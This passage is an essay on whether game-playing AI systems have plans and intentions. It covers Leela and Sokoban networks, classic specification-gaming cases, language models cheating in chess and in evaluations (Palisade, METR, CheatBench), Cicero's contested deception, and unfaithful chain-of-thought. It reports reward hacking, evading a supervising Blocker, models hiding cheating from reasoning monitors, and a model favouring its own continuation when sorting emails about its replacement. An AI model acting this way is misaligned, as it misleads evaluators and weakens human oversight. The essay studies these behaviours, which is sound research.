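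In 68.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the network played a quiet move instead of the solution, which usually involved a sacrifice. The researchers suspected that the late layers favour safe play. When they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same change but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

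A plan represented in a network can therefore influence it without being the plan it acts on. Similarly, a human player may see that a sacrifice works but choose not to play it, and we would not say that she intended the sacrifice. An investigator who found the look-ahead but did not check the network's output would have attributed to it an intention to checkmate that was inconsistent with the move it played.

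In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose. The researchers obtained these estimates by giving the network the two later positions as new inputs, but its input when it chose the move was only the current position. The result therefore does not show that the network acted against a judgement it had already made, as a person with weakness of will does.

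Sandmann and colleagues reran the search that supplies Leela's training targets on these positions, and it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. Had the positions occurred in training, the score would have favoured the solution, so a faulty training score does not explain the quiet moves. The network had probably learned a caution that helps in most games and applied it in positions where it does not.

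The Sokoban network comes closer to commitment in Bratman's sense than Leela's does, because it carries its plan in memory. Taufeeque and Tucker's team repeatedly erased what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step, but let the network recompute them from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with only 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. The network evidently relies on its earlier planning.

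Even so, the network gives up a plan readily. In the 2024 experiments, when the researchers steered it towards a poor plan and then stopped, it usually formed a better one and followed that. This could be sensible reconsideration, but the researchers also suggest that, because they had changed the activations at only one square, those elsewhere still held the old plan. Testing for commitment would require installing a complete plan that is just as good as the alternative and seeing whether the network keeps to it after the steering ends.

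### When researchers find no plan

A failed search for a plan is weak evidence that there is none, because a probe can find only what its designers thought to look for, and only in a form it can detect. For example, in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that a Sokoban-playing network compared competing plans, but reported low confidence in this result. A year later, Taufeeque and colleagues found competing paths in the same kind of network and traced the weights through which the stronger path suppresses the weaker one.

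Interventions can fail for similar reasons. Steering the agent's own movements succeeded in at most 20.7% of cases with the 2024 probe, compared with 53.2% with the path channels. The probe did worse because it had also picked up activations that merely accompanied the plan. Some of the remaining failures with the path channels occurred while the agent was pushing a box, when these channels don't affect its next step.

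A network also need not store a plan in the activations of the squares the plan concerns. Jenner and colleagues expected to find future moves there because Leela computes its final move from the activations of the squares involved. They found the player's own next move, but only a much weaker trace of the opponent's reply, and they don't know why. The network may treat the reply as obvious or store it in some other form.

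### Search trees that anyone can read

Investigators don't need these methods to find the lines that a searching program examines. Leela normally plays as a full engine, with its network guiding a search like AlphaGo's. The search tree lists each continuation in ordinary chess moves, with the program's estimate of the resulting position and the number of times the search visited it. For the knight sacrifice, the tree would explicitly list the pawn's capture and the rook's mate, and an investigator could delete either and run the search again.

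Such a tree can support all three levels at once. It shows the next move, the later moves that make it good, and the predicted result that the program uses to compare moves. Researchers used parts of AlphaZero's search tree as explanations when they taught its concepts to grandmasters.

The tree contains many lines that the program examined and rejected, so a line's presence there does not make it the program's plan. When a line stops before the end of the game, its value comes from the network, and the basis for that value is still hard to interpret. The network may rate the last position in a line highly because of an attack three moves later, but the tree will not show that attack.

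The network's move probabilities also affect what the search finds. In the forgotten puzzles, Leela's final layer gives the winning move a low probability, so the search is slow to explore it. Sandmann and colleagues found that the engine plays the solution if it has enough time to search, but needs less searching when the second-to-last layer's move choices guide it.

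## Recorded cases in which a high score departed from what the designers intended

Designers rarely examine a network's activations or search tree while it is scoring well. In most of the classic cases of specification gaming, they discovered the problem by watching the agent play. The best-known cases date from 2013 to 2019 and involve agents far simpler than today's, but they are still useful because it is easy to see what earned points and what the designers had wanted instead.

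### Agents that circled, died and paused

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, the boat-racing game that was the model for the invented race used earlier to compare formal definitions. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course, although most people take the goal to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The agent circled in a lagoon, repeatedly knocking over the same three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players. The researchers had included the game in an internal set of tests because they assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and they discovered that it did not when they trained the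 agent.

In Road Runner, the player runs from the Coyote and scores by eating birdseed and knocking the Coyote out. Agents playing the game learned to kill themselves at a precise moment that sends them back to repeat part of Level 1. They earn more points there than on the unfamiliar Level 2. This behaviour was already known when Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to train an agent that scored well without dying on Level 1.

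The researchers tried to prevent this by watching an agent for four and a half hours and blocking its fatal moves. They then trained a second network, the Blocker, to take over the blocking. Deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames the agent was dying almost as often as an unsupervised one. Videos showed it running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner, where it stayed until the Coyote killed it. The corner looked unlike the rest of the level, which is presumably why the Blocker failed to block the fatal moves there. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate fell by a factor of 20.

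The third case comes from the arcade game Q*bert, in which the player hops between platforms to complete each level while avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained networks to play it with an evolution strategy. At each step, their program made 798 slightly altered copies of a network, let each play a game, and averaged the 50 highest scorers to make the next network. One of the resulting players stopped completing the level and instead repeatedly jumped off the edge whenever an enemy was next to it. The enemy followed and died, which earned enough points to replace the lost life. Another player completed the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. The platforms began to blink, and it gained close to a million points before time ran out. The researchers noticed both behaviours by watching the games, but did not know why the second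 one worked.

Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, built a program that plays Nintendo games by search. From a short recording of a person playing, it finds values in the console's memory that tend to go up, such as the level number or the player's position. It then tries out many continuations of the game and follows one that raises those values, which Murphy wanted to stand in for winning. This worked well for Super Mario Bros., but in Tetris the program stacked the blocks worse than a random player would, probably because placing any piece adds a few points. It never completed a line, and just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused.

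### Surprises in hide-and-seek

An agent can also behave in ways its designers did not expect without defeating their purpose. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. At each step after a preparation period, the hiders gained 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite score. Neither team received points for using the objects.

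After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to build shelters by moving boxes together and locking them in place. The seekers took another 75 million games to learn to climb in with ramps, and the hiders took 10 million more to learn to lock the ramps away at the edge of the play area. The researchers thought this would be the last stage. But by 380 million games, the seekers were using the locked ramps to climb onto boxes, which they rode to the shelter. They could do this because the simulation let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground. Quanta Magazine reports that the researchers had predicted the chasing and the forts but did not expect this "box surfing". OpenAI says it did not know its environment supported some of these strategies.

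Box surfing was not specification gaming, because the researchers wanted to find out what competition would produce and were pleased with the result. Packt Hub lists another surprise that presumably pleased them less. Hiders occasionally learned to take a box and run away with it endlessly, unless the designers penalised leaving the play area. The published version of the game deducts 10 points from an agent that strays too far.

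### Language models that go around the task

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, told language models to win against a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. Language models at that time had almost no chance of beating such an engine honestly. Some models interfered with the game instead of playing it. According to Time magazine, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games and DeepSeek's R1 in 11%. Others, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

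All these models are now out of date, and a single game is weak evidence about models in general. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) call the chess study's setting a toy and test models in eight others, most of them unrelated to programming. In one, a model has to summarise several articles, but the file for one article is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 looked at the code that would grade its work, saw that it checked only the format, and invented a summary. Every leading model they tested exploited its task at least sometimes in most of the settings. They also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement training on reasoning tasks, and found that the training raised the rate of exploitation by 32% to 170%.

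The exploits of the boat and the Q*bert players earned the reward used to train them. The language models were not being trained during these tests, and they applied tendencies acquired in earlier training to tasks they may never have seen.

Evaluators can have difficulty deciding what counts as success. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. In its June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR counted the model as cheating if it exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed, as when it obtained hidden information about the expected answer. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. The estimate of its time horizon depends almost entirely on how one scores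 these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate.

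### How winning hides the departure

A table of results would have shown that the boat scored 20% above the human average, but not that it earned its points in the lagoon. A score adds up what the designers chose to count, so someone who sees only the score cannot distinguish two ways of earning it. An average gives even less information because it omits the variation between games. The Q*bert network that triggered the blinking platforms averaged 263,242 points over 30 test games, but 22 of those games had low scores. The other eight must therefore have averaged nearly a million points, and probably no game came close to the overall average.

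Training also tends to spread an exploit once an agent has found it. If 50 of the 798 copies in the evolution strategy happened to find a flaw that gave higher scores than ordinary play, the program would make the next network entirely from those 50. A stronger search for high scores is therefore also more likely to find mistakes in the scoring.

Observers then read the score as a sign of the intended skill. If we hear that an agent outscores people at a racing game, we assume it races well, because a person with that score would know what a race is and would usually have been trying to win it. Similarly, in METR's case, someone might assume that a model that passes a programming test can write the program. They would then put the model's time horizon about 24 times higher than METR's estimate with cheating counted as failure.

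Failure is much harder to misread than a high score, and Murphy's program was clearly bad at Tetris. A second measurement can also expose a departure from what the designers intended, but only if they already know what else to count. Saunders and colleagues caught the new Road Runner exploit because they were counting deaths as well as points.

Designers often do not know exactly what they want until they see behaviour they dislike. Chrabaszcz and colleagues deliberately let a game continue after the player's first death so that networks could learn strategies spanning several lives. Repeated suicide for an extra life is one such strategy, and probably no one had thought of it beforehand and wanted to exclude it. Booth, Knox and colleagues describe experts designing rewards by ad hoc trial and error, because agents have difficulty learning from a reward that comes only with final success.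 As designers refine the reward in this way, they also work out more exactly what they want.

"What the designers intended" can mean an aim they had before training or a judgement they made after seeing what the agent did. Before training began, OpenAI wanted the boat to finish the race, but the score did not reward finishing. The designers of hide-and-seek probably had no opinion about hiders running off with boxes until one did it.

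METR cautions that a fall in detected misbehaviour could mean that models have become better at avoiding detection, and not necessarily that cheating has become rarer as designers learn to spot it. METR therefore found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, as it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse.

### What the boat was trying to do

The boat might have been aiming to circle, to hit the targets, to raise its score or to defy the people who wanted it to race. The evidence is strongest for the targets, because the boat timed its movement to arrive as they reappeared, which it would not have needed to do just to circle. A better test, which OpenAI does not report, would be to move the targets to another part of the lagoon without retraining the agent. If the boat followed them, it had been circling to hit them, but if it kept turning in empty water, circling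 had become a habit, as lever-pressing had for the rats that no longer wanted the food.

It is harder to show that the boat was aiming at the score because, as in Turner's argument about reward, its network need not have represented points at all. Removing the points for hitting targets would not settle whether it did, because a network that was no longer being trained would probably keep hitting them anyway.

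Nothing suggests that the boat was defying its designers. To do so, it would have needed some representation of what they wanted, and they had put nothing about the race into its reward. Leaving the race unfinished describes what the boat did but not what it was aiming at, just as clicking out a rhythm does for the man at Anscombe's pump. The AI Incident Database names the AI as the cause of this incident and classifies the intent as "Unintentional", based on whether the outcome was expected. OpenAI certainly did not expect the circling, but hitting those targets was as close to intentional as anything the boat did.

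There is less reason to think that the Q*bert player with the million-point score intended its exploit. The researchers made it wait a random number of steps, up to 30, before each test game, and this delay usually stopped it from triggering the bug. A player trying to make the platforms blink would have adjusted its jumps to the new start. This one seems to have had a sequence of moves that happened to work from certain starting points, which training preserved because it raised the score.

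Murphy's program searches through possible continuations, so one can ask what it predicted a pause would achieve. In another game, Bubble Bobble, it paused for about a thousand frames when its character was in danger. It resumed when one of its randomly generated continuations looked good, and then killed three monsters. The pause was useful as a means to an end, even if the program did not choose it for that reason. Murphy suspects that the program counted pausing itself as modest progress because some values in memory, such as the position in the music, kept rising.

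The same may have been true in Tetris. If so, the program paused to keep some counters going up, and "it paused to avoid losing" gives a person's reason for pausing rather than the program's. Some evidence against this is that the program stacked its blocks a little more sensibly as the screen filled, which Murphy attributes to the end of the game appearing in some of its continuations. If he is right, losing did count against a move. Murphy could test this explanation of the pause by removing the rising counters from the program's measure of progress and seeing whether it still paused.

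### What cheating requires

A chess beginner who castles out of check because nobody has taught her the rule makes an illegal move but does not cheat. A cheat knows the rule, or at least what the other people involved expect, sees that his action goes against it, and acts anyway to gain an advantage. An agent can therefore intend to cheat only if it can represent a rule or a wish and recognise that its own action conflicts with it.

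None of the older agents gives us reason to think it could do this. The hiders that stayed inside the play area were avoiding a loss of 10 points, and nothing in their training distinguished a forbidden action from one that only lowered their score.

The Road Runner agent comes closest to deliberate evasion. Saunders and colleagues write that it "learns to intentionally kill itself" and call it adversarial. It moved its deaths to a corner where its supervisor, the Blocker, failed to stop them, which in a person would be strong evidence of evasion. But the agent saw only the screen and had no need to represent a supervisor. The Blocker's interventions brought a penalty, while a death it missed brought more points, so training made deaths in the corner more likely. The researchers compare the process to a random search for images that the Blocker misclassifies. It may be fair to say that the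 agent died on purpose to replay the level, but not that it meant to get around anyone.

Language models can read rules, and rules affect what they do. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that explicitly telling models not to exploit a particular feature of their environment substantially reduced the exploitation but did not eliminate it. The rule made a difference, so it counts as a cause by List's test, and the models must have represented it in some form. A general appeal to honesty may also have an effect. In a small self-published pilot, echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used its opponent's chess engine to choose moves in three of ten games. In ten other games, played after a 95-word agreement about honesty that never mentioned engines, it never did this and lost every game. These numbers are too small to establish much. Even if the agreement had no effect,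 all three games with cheating would fall in the group without it about one time in ten (120/1,140).

The best evidence that a model can knowingly break a rule, rather than fail to see that it applies, comes from CheatBench, a set of tasks in which researchers at the Center for AI Safety deliberately left ready-made answers within a model's reach. According to Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026), one of Anthropic's Opus models had failed seven times to design a protein when it found a file of another agent's designs. It wrote that looking at the designs or copying them would be wrong, and its next action was to read the file. If what a model writes is a fair guide to its reasons, which is disputed, then this model applied a standard to its own action and acted against it, which is what we require before calling a person a cheat.

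Such cases may not be rare. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran five leading models through 475 tests each and caught all five cheating. Considering whether an action counted as cheating did not stop a model from taking it. The institute does not think the models were trying to deceive anyone, but they could still have intended to cheat, because someone may break a rule to win without caring whether others find out.

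Varying how much a model reasons gives evidence about whether its exploits are purposeful, without relying on the model's own account. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that more reasoning should make exploits rarer if they are something like reflexes and models reason in broadly well-meaning ways, but could make them more common if they are purposeful. All six models they tested exploited their tasks more often with high reasoning effort than with low. By contrast, more search made KataGo fall for the cyclic attack less often, as one would expect of a mistake.

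However, the difference was small, and for three of the six models the error bars overlapped. Two Claude models also exploited their tasks at least as often with no reasoning as with a lot of it. Some exploits may therefore come from habits learned in training and others from deliberation, and an overall rate does not distinguish the two.

Another of their tests compares two versions of an email to narrow down a model's aim. The model sorts a user's emails, marking each one to read or to ignore. One email recommends a better assistant, which would replace either the model itself or the user's assistant for Slack, a workplace chat program. The researchers count only how much more often the model marks the email to ignore when the model itself would be replaced. A model that is merely careless with recommendations would ignore both versions equally often. A difference shows that the threat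 to the model's own position affects its choice, but leaves open whether it wants a good rating or wants to avoid being replaced.

### Cheating as the designers' mistake

Some would say that what gets called "cheating" is only a mistake by the designers. DeepMind (2020) explains the boat's behaviour this way. The points for targets made going in circles the best policy, and the agent learned it. On this view, the training worked perfectly and the fault lay in the reward.

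DeepMind noted in its explanation that the reward for targets was not potential-based, which also suggests a repair. If the designers instead used potential-based shaping to reward progress around the course, the boat's gains and losses over a lap of the lagoon would cancel, ignoring discounting, as they did for the chess agent rewarded for its material lead. The designers would also have to add a reward for finishing. The same learning procedure could then produce a boat that races, and it would be odd to describe this change as making a dishonest agent honest.

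The strongest support for this view is that whether we call something an exploit depends heavily on what the designers wanted, and an agent's intentions cannot depend on a wish that nobody communicated to it. In Super Mario Bros., Murphy's program used a bug that lets Mario stomp on an enemy above him as long as he is moving downward, and Murphy counts such tricks among the things he enjoys about the program. Box surfing relied on a quirk of the simulated physics, and the designers published it as a success. If OpenAI had wanted to know how many points a boat could collect, it would have considered the circling an excellent result, although nothing inside the boat would have been different.

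This view is right for the older agents but incomplete for language models, because a designer's mistake and an agent's cheating can occur together. A teacher who leaves the answers to a test on her desk has made a mistake, which explains why a pupil could copy them and gain marks by doing so. The pupil has still cheated if he knew he was not supposed to copy them.

The published rates do not show what the models knew. Palisade told its models to win, and a model could take this to mean producing a winning position by any means the computer allowed. Such a model would have misunderstood the task-setters' wishes rather than knowingly gone against them. CheatBench left answers out for its models and did not expressly forbid their use. Its overall cheating rates, from 48.2% for GPT-6 Astra to 81.5% for xAI's Grok 4.6, may therefore include generous readings of the task as well as knowing violations.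 The rates also vary with the kind of task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of certain game-related tasks but in all tasks that involved work such as writing reports.

Two changes to the chess experiment would help show whether the model intends to cheat. The researchers could explicitly forbid interfering with the game and check that the model can say which actions the rule excludes. They could also test it against both a weak opponent and a strong one. If it played honestly against the opponent it could beat and interfered only against the one it couldn't, that would show that it broke a rule it understood in order to win, which is nearly all that an intention to cheat requires.

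## What language-model players say they intend, and what observers attribute to players

Anscombe ordered the descriptions of an action by asking "Why?" A chess engine cannot answer that question, but a language model will answer it fluently. Because it has learned from many texts in which people explain their moves, it can give a reason that fits a move without having used that reason to choose it. Its answer is evidence of its intention only if the process that produced the move also shaped the answer.

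### How Cicero's plans shaped its messages

The designers of Cicero, Meta's agent for the board game Diplomacy, created such a connection deliberately. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, then all move at once. Their promises are not binding. Cicero played 40 games in an online league and averaged a score of 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4% (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*).

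Cicero has a planner that predicts the other players' moves and chooses Cicero's, and a language model that writes its messages. An "intent" connects the two. It is a set of planned actions for Cicero and the player it is writing to. More exactly, the intent of a message is the set of moves that the sender and recipient would most likely make, now and over the next few turns, if neither wrote anything more. An intent in this sense covers only moves on the board. It leaves out the purposes a human player may have in writing a message, such as winning trust or hiding a threat.

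To train the language model, Bakhtin and colleagues needed to label each message in a collection of human games with the intent behind it. They trained another model to predict moves from conversations in which the players seemed truthful, and used its predictions as the labels. They did not use the moves that players went on to make, because people lie and change their minds. The language model then learned to write messages that fitted the labels. During a game, the planner supplies the label. If it plans a move into Bulgaria with the recipient's help, the language model may write a request for support there.

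Changing Cicero's plan changes its messages. Bakhtin and colleagues gave Cicero, playing England, three different plans in the same position. When the plan was to land an army in Belgium with French support, Cicero asked France for that support. When the plan was to land the army in Norway, it asked whether Russia minded. Experts rated messages from 126 situations and found 93% consistent with the planned moves, compared with 83% for a version that was given the position but not the plan.

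Cicero's messages are only partly tied to its plan, however. The planner chooses moves only for the current turn, and a model that imitates human players supplies the part of the intent that concerns later turns. Cicero also recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, so a message can be true when sent and false by the time the players move.

A promise does have some influence on the final choice. Cicero plays the action a with the highest value of

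u(a) + 0.003 × ln τ(a)

where u(a) is the action's expected value and τ(a) is the probability that a human player would choose it after the same conversation. Suppose that, after a promise not to attack, a human would be 100 times as likely to hold back as to attack. The formula then favours holding back by 0.003 × ln 100, or about 0.014. If values run from 0 to 1, like shares of the final score, Cicero will break the promise whenever attacking gains it more than 1.4 percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its messages would affect its relationships over the rest of the game.

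### Whether Cicero lied

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". In a Reddit Q&A, the team's account, MetaAI_Official, wrote that Cicero may change its mind about its moves but "does not intentionally lie". Vice's *Meta’s Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* accepted this claim. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined game records and called Cicero "an expert liar".

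In Park and colleagues' best example, Cicero was playing France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that the two of them were ready to attack. Park and colleagues point out that a change of mind cannot explain this, because Cicero made the plan with Germany before it promised to defend England.

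There are at least two possible explanations. The promise concerned what Cicero would do if someone invaded later, so the relevant part of the intent may have come from the model that imitates humans. Cicero would then have been writing what a friendly French player might write, and the promise would not have served any plan. Alternatively, the planner may have chosen moves that depended on England leaving itself undefended, and the promise may have helped bring that about. The intents Cicero computed that turn would help decide between these explanations.

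The case for intentional deception is weaker in another of their examples. Cicero's servers failed for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. This false reply may have helped Cicero pass as human, but it didn't correspond to any move Cicero had planned. The language model had learned from people's conversations during games, and people give excuses like this.

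The messages Cicero did not send may be the clearest sign that it intended to mislead. An opponent who was told about a planned attack could prepare for it, so Bakhtin and colleagues added a filter. It predicted how all the players would respond to each candidate message and removed the message if the response would make Cicero's planned action less valuable. The filter would have allowed a candid message that had no effect on anyone's moves. By the counterfactual tests that Ward and colleagues use, Cicero therefore withheld information in order to influence what its opponents did. This concealment is not lying, but it is easier to trace to a working part of the program than any of Cicero's false statements.

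Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "deception". Park and colleagues define it as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth, and they say this does not require a system to have beliefs or goals. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also classifies Cicero as deceptive because of what it causes others to accept, even though its designers tried to make it honest. Meta's claim was about what Cicero intended, but a program could meet these definitions without intending to deceive.

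In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues measured how often Cicero broke its promises. They ran 24 games between Cicero and people who knew a computer was taking part. The human players marked each message they received as true or a lie, and each one they sent as true, a lie or neutral. A program compared the moves players promised with the moves they made.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Recipient suspected a lie | Program detected a broken promise |
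|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a human | 6,960 | 14.4% | 0.76% |
| Human to a human | 2,276 | 7.1% | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | Not measured | 1.2% |

People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected one another, although the program flagged broken promises about half as often in Cicero's messages as in theirs. Only 51% of the program's detections were correct, and it could not recognise a false offer of alliance that named no specific move. The comparison is therefore rough, but it does not support the view that Cicero lied unusually often. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous".

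Cicero also did not depend much on its messages to win, at least against copies of itself. In 180 such games, the most useful form of communication gained it an estimated 0.2 supply centres (the territories that count towards victory), and the true effect may have been zero. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia gained it 2.8 centres.

### Reasons that a model writes before it answers

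Researchers know that Cicero's plans shaped its messages because they built it that way. Current language models have no separate planner like Cicero's. Many write out their reasoning before they act, and readers naturally take this text as a record of how the model reached its decision.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the suggested answer when it saw the hint, the hint had probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. They also trained a model in settings where a faulty score rewarded wrong answers. It learned to exploit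 the fault more than 99% of the time, but in most of these settings it mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

A model can also justify each of two incompatible answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) describes asking models whether one thing is larger than another, then asking again in a new conversation with the two things swapped. Sometimes a model answered yes both times, or no both times, with a plausible argument for each answer. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

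Written reasoning can still be very informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), researchers at OpenAI had one model check another model's programming work for cheating. The monitoring model caught 95% of cases when it could read the other model's reasoning and 60% when it could see only the other model's actions. But after the researchers trained the second model to avoid reasoning that revealed cheating, it often kept cheating and no longer wrote about it.

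These results are less inconsistent than they look, because the tasks differ in how much writing they require. A hint can change which of four answers a model picks without any written reasoning, but it is hard for a model to carry out a cheat with several steps without working through them in writing. A model's explanation of a single chess move therefore deserves less trust than the notes it writes while editing game files, as some models did in Palisade's chess study. Newer models have since replaced all those in these experiments, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. Investigators still rely on what models write, and in August 2026 METR used transcripts from a group of OpenAI's agents to attribute a motive to them.

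Some agents store their goals in words and use them to plan. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses agents in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent has a file of sentences describing its goals, observations and plans. Its program feeds the relevant sentences to a language model, which writes the next plan. One agent, whose file contained the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, went round the town inviting the residents and asking what activities they would like. The sentence in its file helped cause this behaviour, which an explanation written afterwards could not have done.

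Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that most theories of belief and desire imply that such agents have both. On one family of theories, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and the agent had this disposition towards the party. Theories that require conscious experience are the main exception. Whichever theory is right, an experimenter can test whether a stored goal guides an agent by replacing the sentence that states the goal and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

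A model's instructions usually state the goal of a game. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games released in March 2026, players receive no instructions and must find out what their actions do and what counts as winning. The best score at release was about 0.5%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context.

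Such games are useful for testing stated aims because a model may write down a wrong guess about the goal. If it then plays towards that wrong goal, the guess is probably guiding its moves. A correct guess is less informative, since good moves would fit it even if the model chose them some other way.

### Four opponents and one random program

Observers attribute intentions even to players that say nothing. Neuroscientists have studied this by scanning people's brains while they play games. In *Imaging the intentional stance in a competitive game* (Gallagher, Jack and colleagues, 2002), volunteers played rock, paper, scissors. One region near the front of the brain was more active when they thought they were playing a person rather than a computer that followed simple rules. In *Can machines think?* (Krach, Hegel and colleagues, 2008), volunteers played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two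 players each decide whether to cooperate. They believed they were playing against a laptop, a simple robot, a human-looking robot and a person. The more human the opponent seemed, the more active were brain regions associated with thinking about other minds.

Abu-Akel, Apperly and colleagues (2020), in *Re-imaging the intentional stance*, object that comparing a person with a rule-following computer mixes two questions, whether the opponent is human and whether it is trying to win. To separate them, they told 24 students they would play rock, paper, scissors against four opponents: a professional player, a person following a fixed script, an artificial intelligence that analysed their strategy, and a computer following a script. In fact, a program chose every move at random. None of the students expressed doubt about who they were playing.

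A network of brain regions associated with thinking about other minds was more active when the students believed their opponent was actively competing, whether human or computer. Believing the opponent was human made a difference in only two of these regions. The sample was small, and people may concentrate harder against an active opponent. But several of the same regions responded when the students read stories about characters with false beliefs, which supports the view that the students were thinking about their opponents' minds.

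The experiment also shows that an attribution can reveal very little about a player. The students responded differently to the four opponents because they had been told different things about each one. All four opponents' moves came from the same random process, and the students could not have corrected their beliefs from the play.

### Cheating robots and reckless machines

Researchers can ask about intentions more directly with questionnaires. In *Do we adopt the intentional stance toward humanoid robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) showed 106 people 34 short picture stories about a child-sized robot called iCub. For each story, participants moved a slider between a mechanical explanation and one that mentioned the robot's mind. In one story, the two explanations were that the robot was losing its balance and that it was trying to cheat by looking at its opponent's cards.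 The average rating was about 41 on a scale from 0 (fully mechanical) to 100 (fully mental), so people leaned towards mechanical explanations but often accepted mental ones.

A person might choose the mental explanation only because it is a convenient way to talk. Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested for this in *Guilty Artificial Minds*. They gave 513 people a story in which a person, a company or an AI-controlled robot knowingly risks causing serious harm. Participants made similar judgments about the blame and mental states of all three. When given the option to say that the robot "knew" of the risk only in a metaphorical sense, they generally did not take it.

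In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), the same researchers varied the abilities of an artificial system that risked poisoning people with a new fertiliser. When the story gave the system more sophisticated abilities, the 347 participants were more willing to say that it knew of the risk, which in turn affected how much they blamed it. They also blamed its human user less. These studies show what people will say about a machine in a story, but they cannot show that the machine knows anything, since it existed only as a few sentences.

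### What makes a game character look purposeful

Game designers rely on the same tendency. Pinchbeck (2008), in *Trigens Can't Swim*, describes how shooting games use very simple programs to suggest minds. In *Doom*, a monster called an imp attacks another monster whose stray shot hits it. The program needs only a rule for retaliation, but players readily see anger because they recognise the response from people. A wounded character that moves faster, shoots more often and aims less accurately looks enraged or frightened, though the designers may have changed only a few numbers.

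Players' existing beliefs about a kind of creature also affect how they interpret its behaviour. The Trigens in *Far Cry* are genetically engineered apes that drown in shallow water and normally stay out of it. Players conclude that they are afraid of water, which fits what people believe about gorillas. The human soldiers in the same game can swim, but once in the water they stay there and shout at their attacker, unable to use their weapons. They then no longer seem to act with purpose, because no sensible person would behave like that. A recording of two bored guards complaining about insects can restore some of the impression of purpose, although it has no effect on how they fight.

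Observers can miss a real pattern in a program's behaviour as well as imagine a motive that it lacks. The designers of *Halo* programmed small aliens to run away when their leader died. At first nobody noticed, so the designers made every alien flee every time, waving its arms and screaming, and half the time one of them shouted that the leader was dead. Even then, they estimated that less than a third of players made the connection.

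People are no better at detecting one another's lies in Diplomacy. In the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran, players marked 162 messages from other humans as lies. The senders had marked 45 of their messages as lies, and only five of those were among the 162. If people misjudge other people this often while playing for hours and reading every word, their impressions of an unfamiliar kind of player deserve even less weight.

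### A partner that can read the moves

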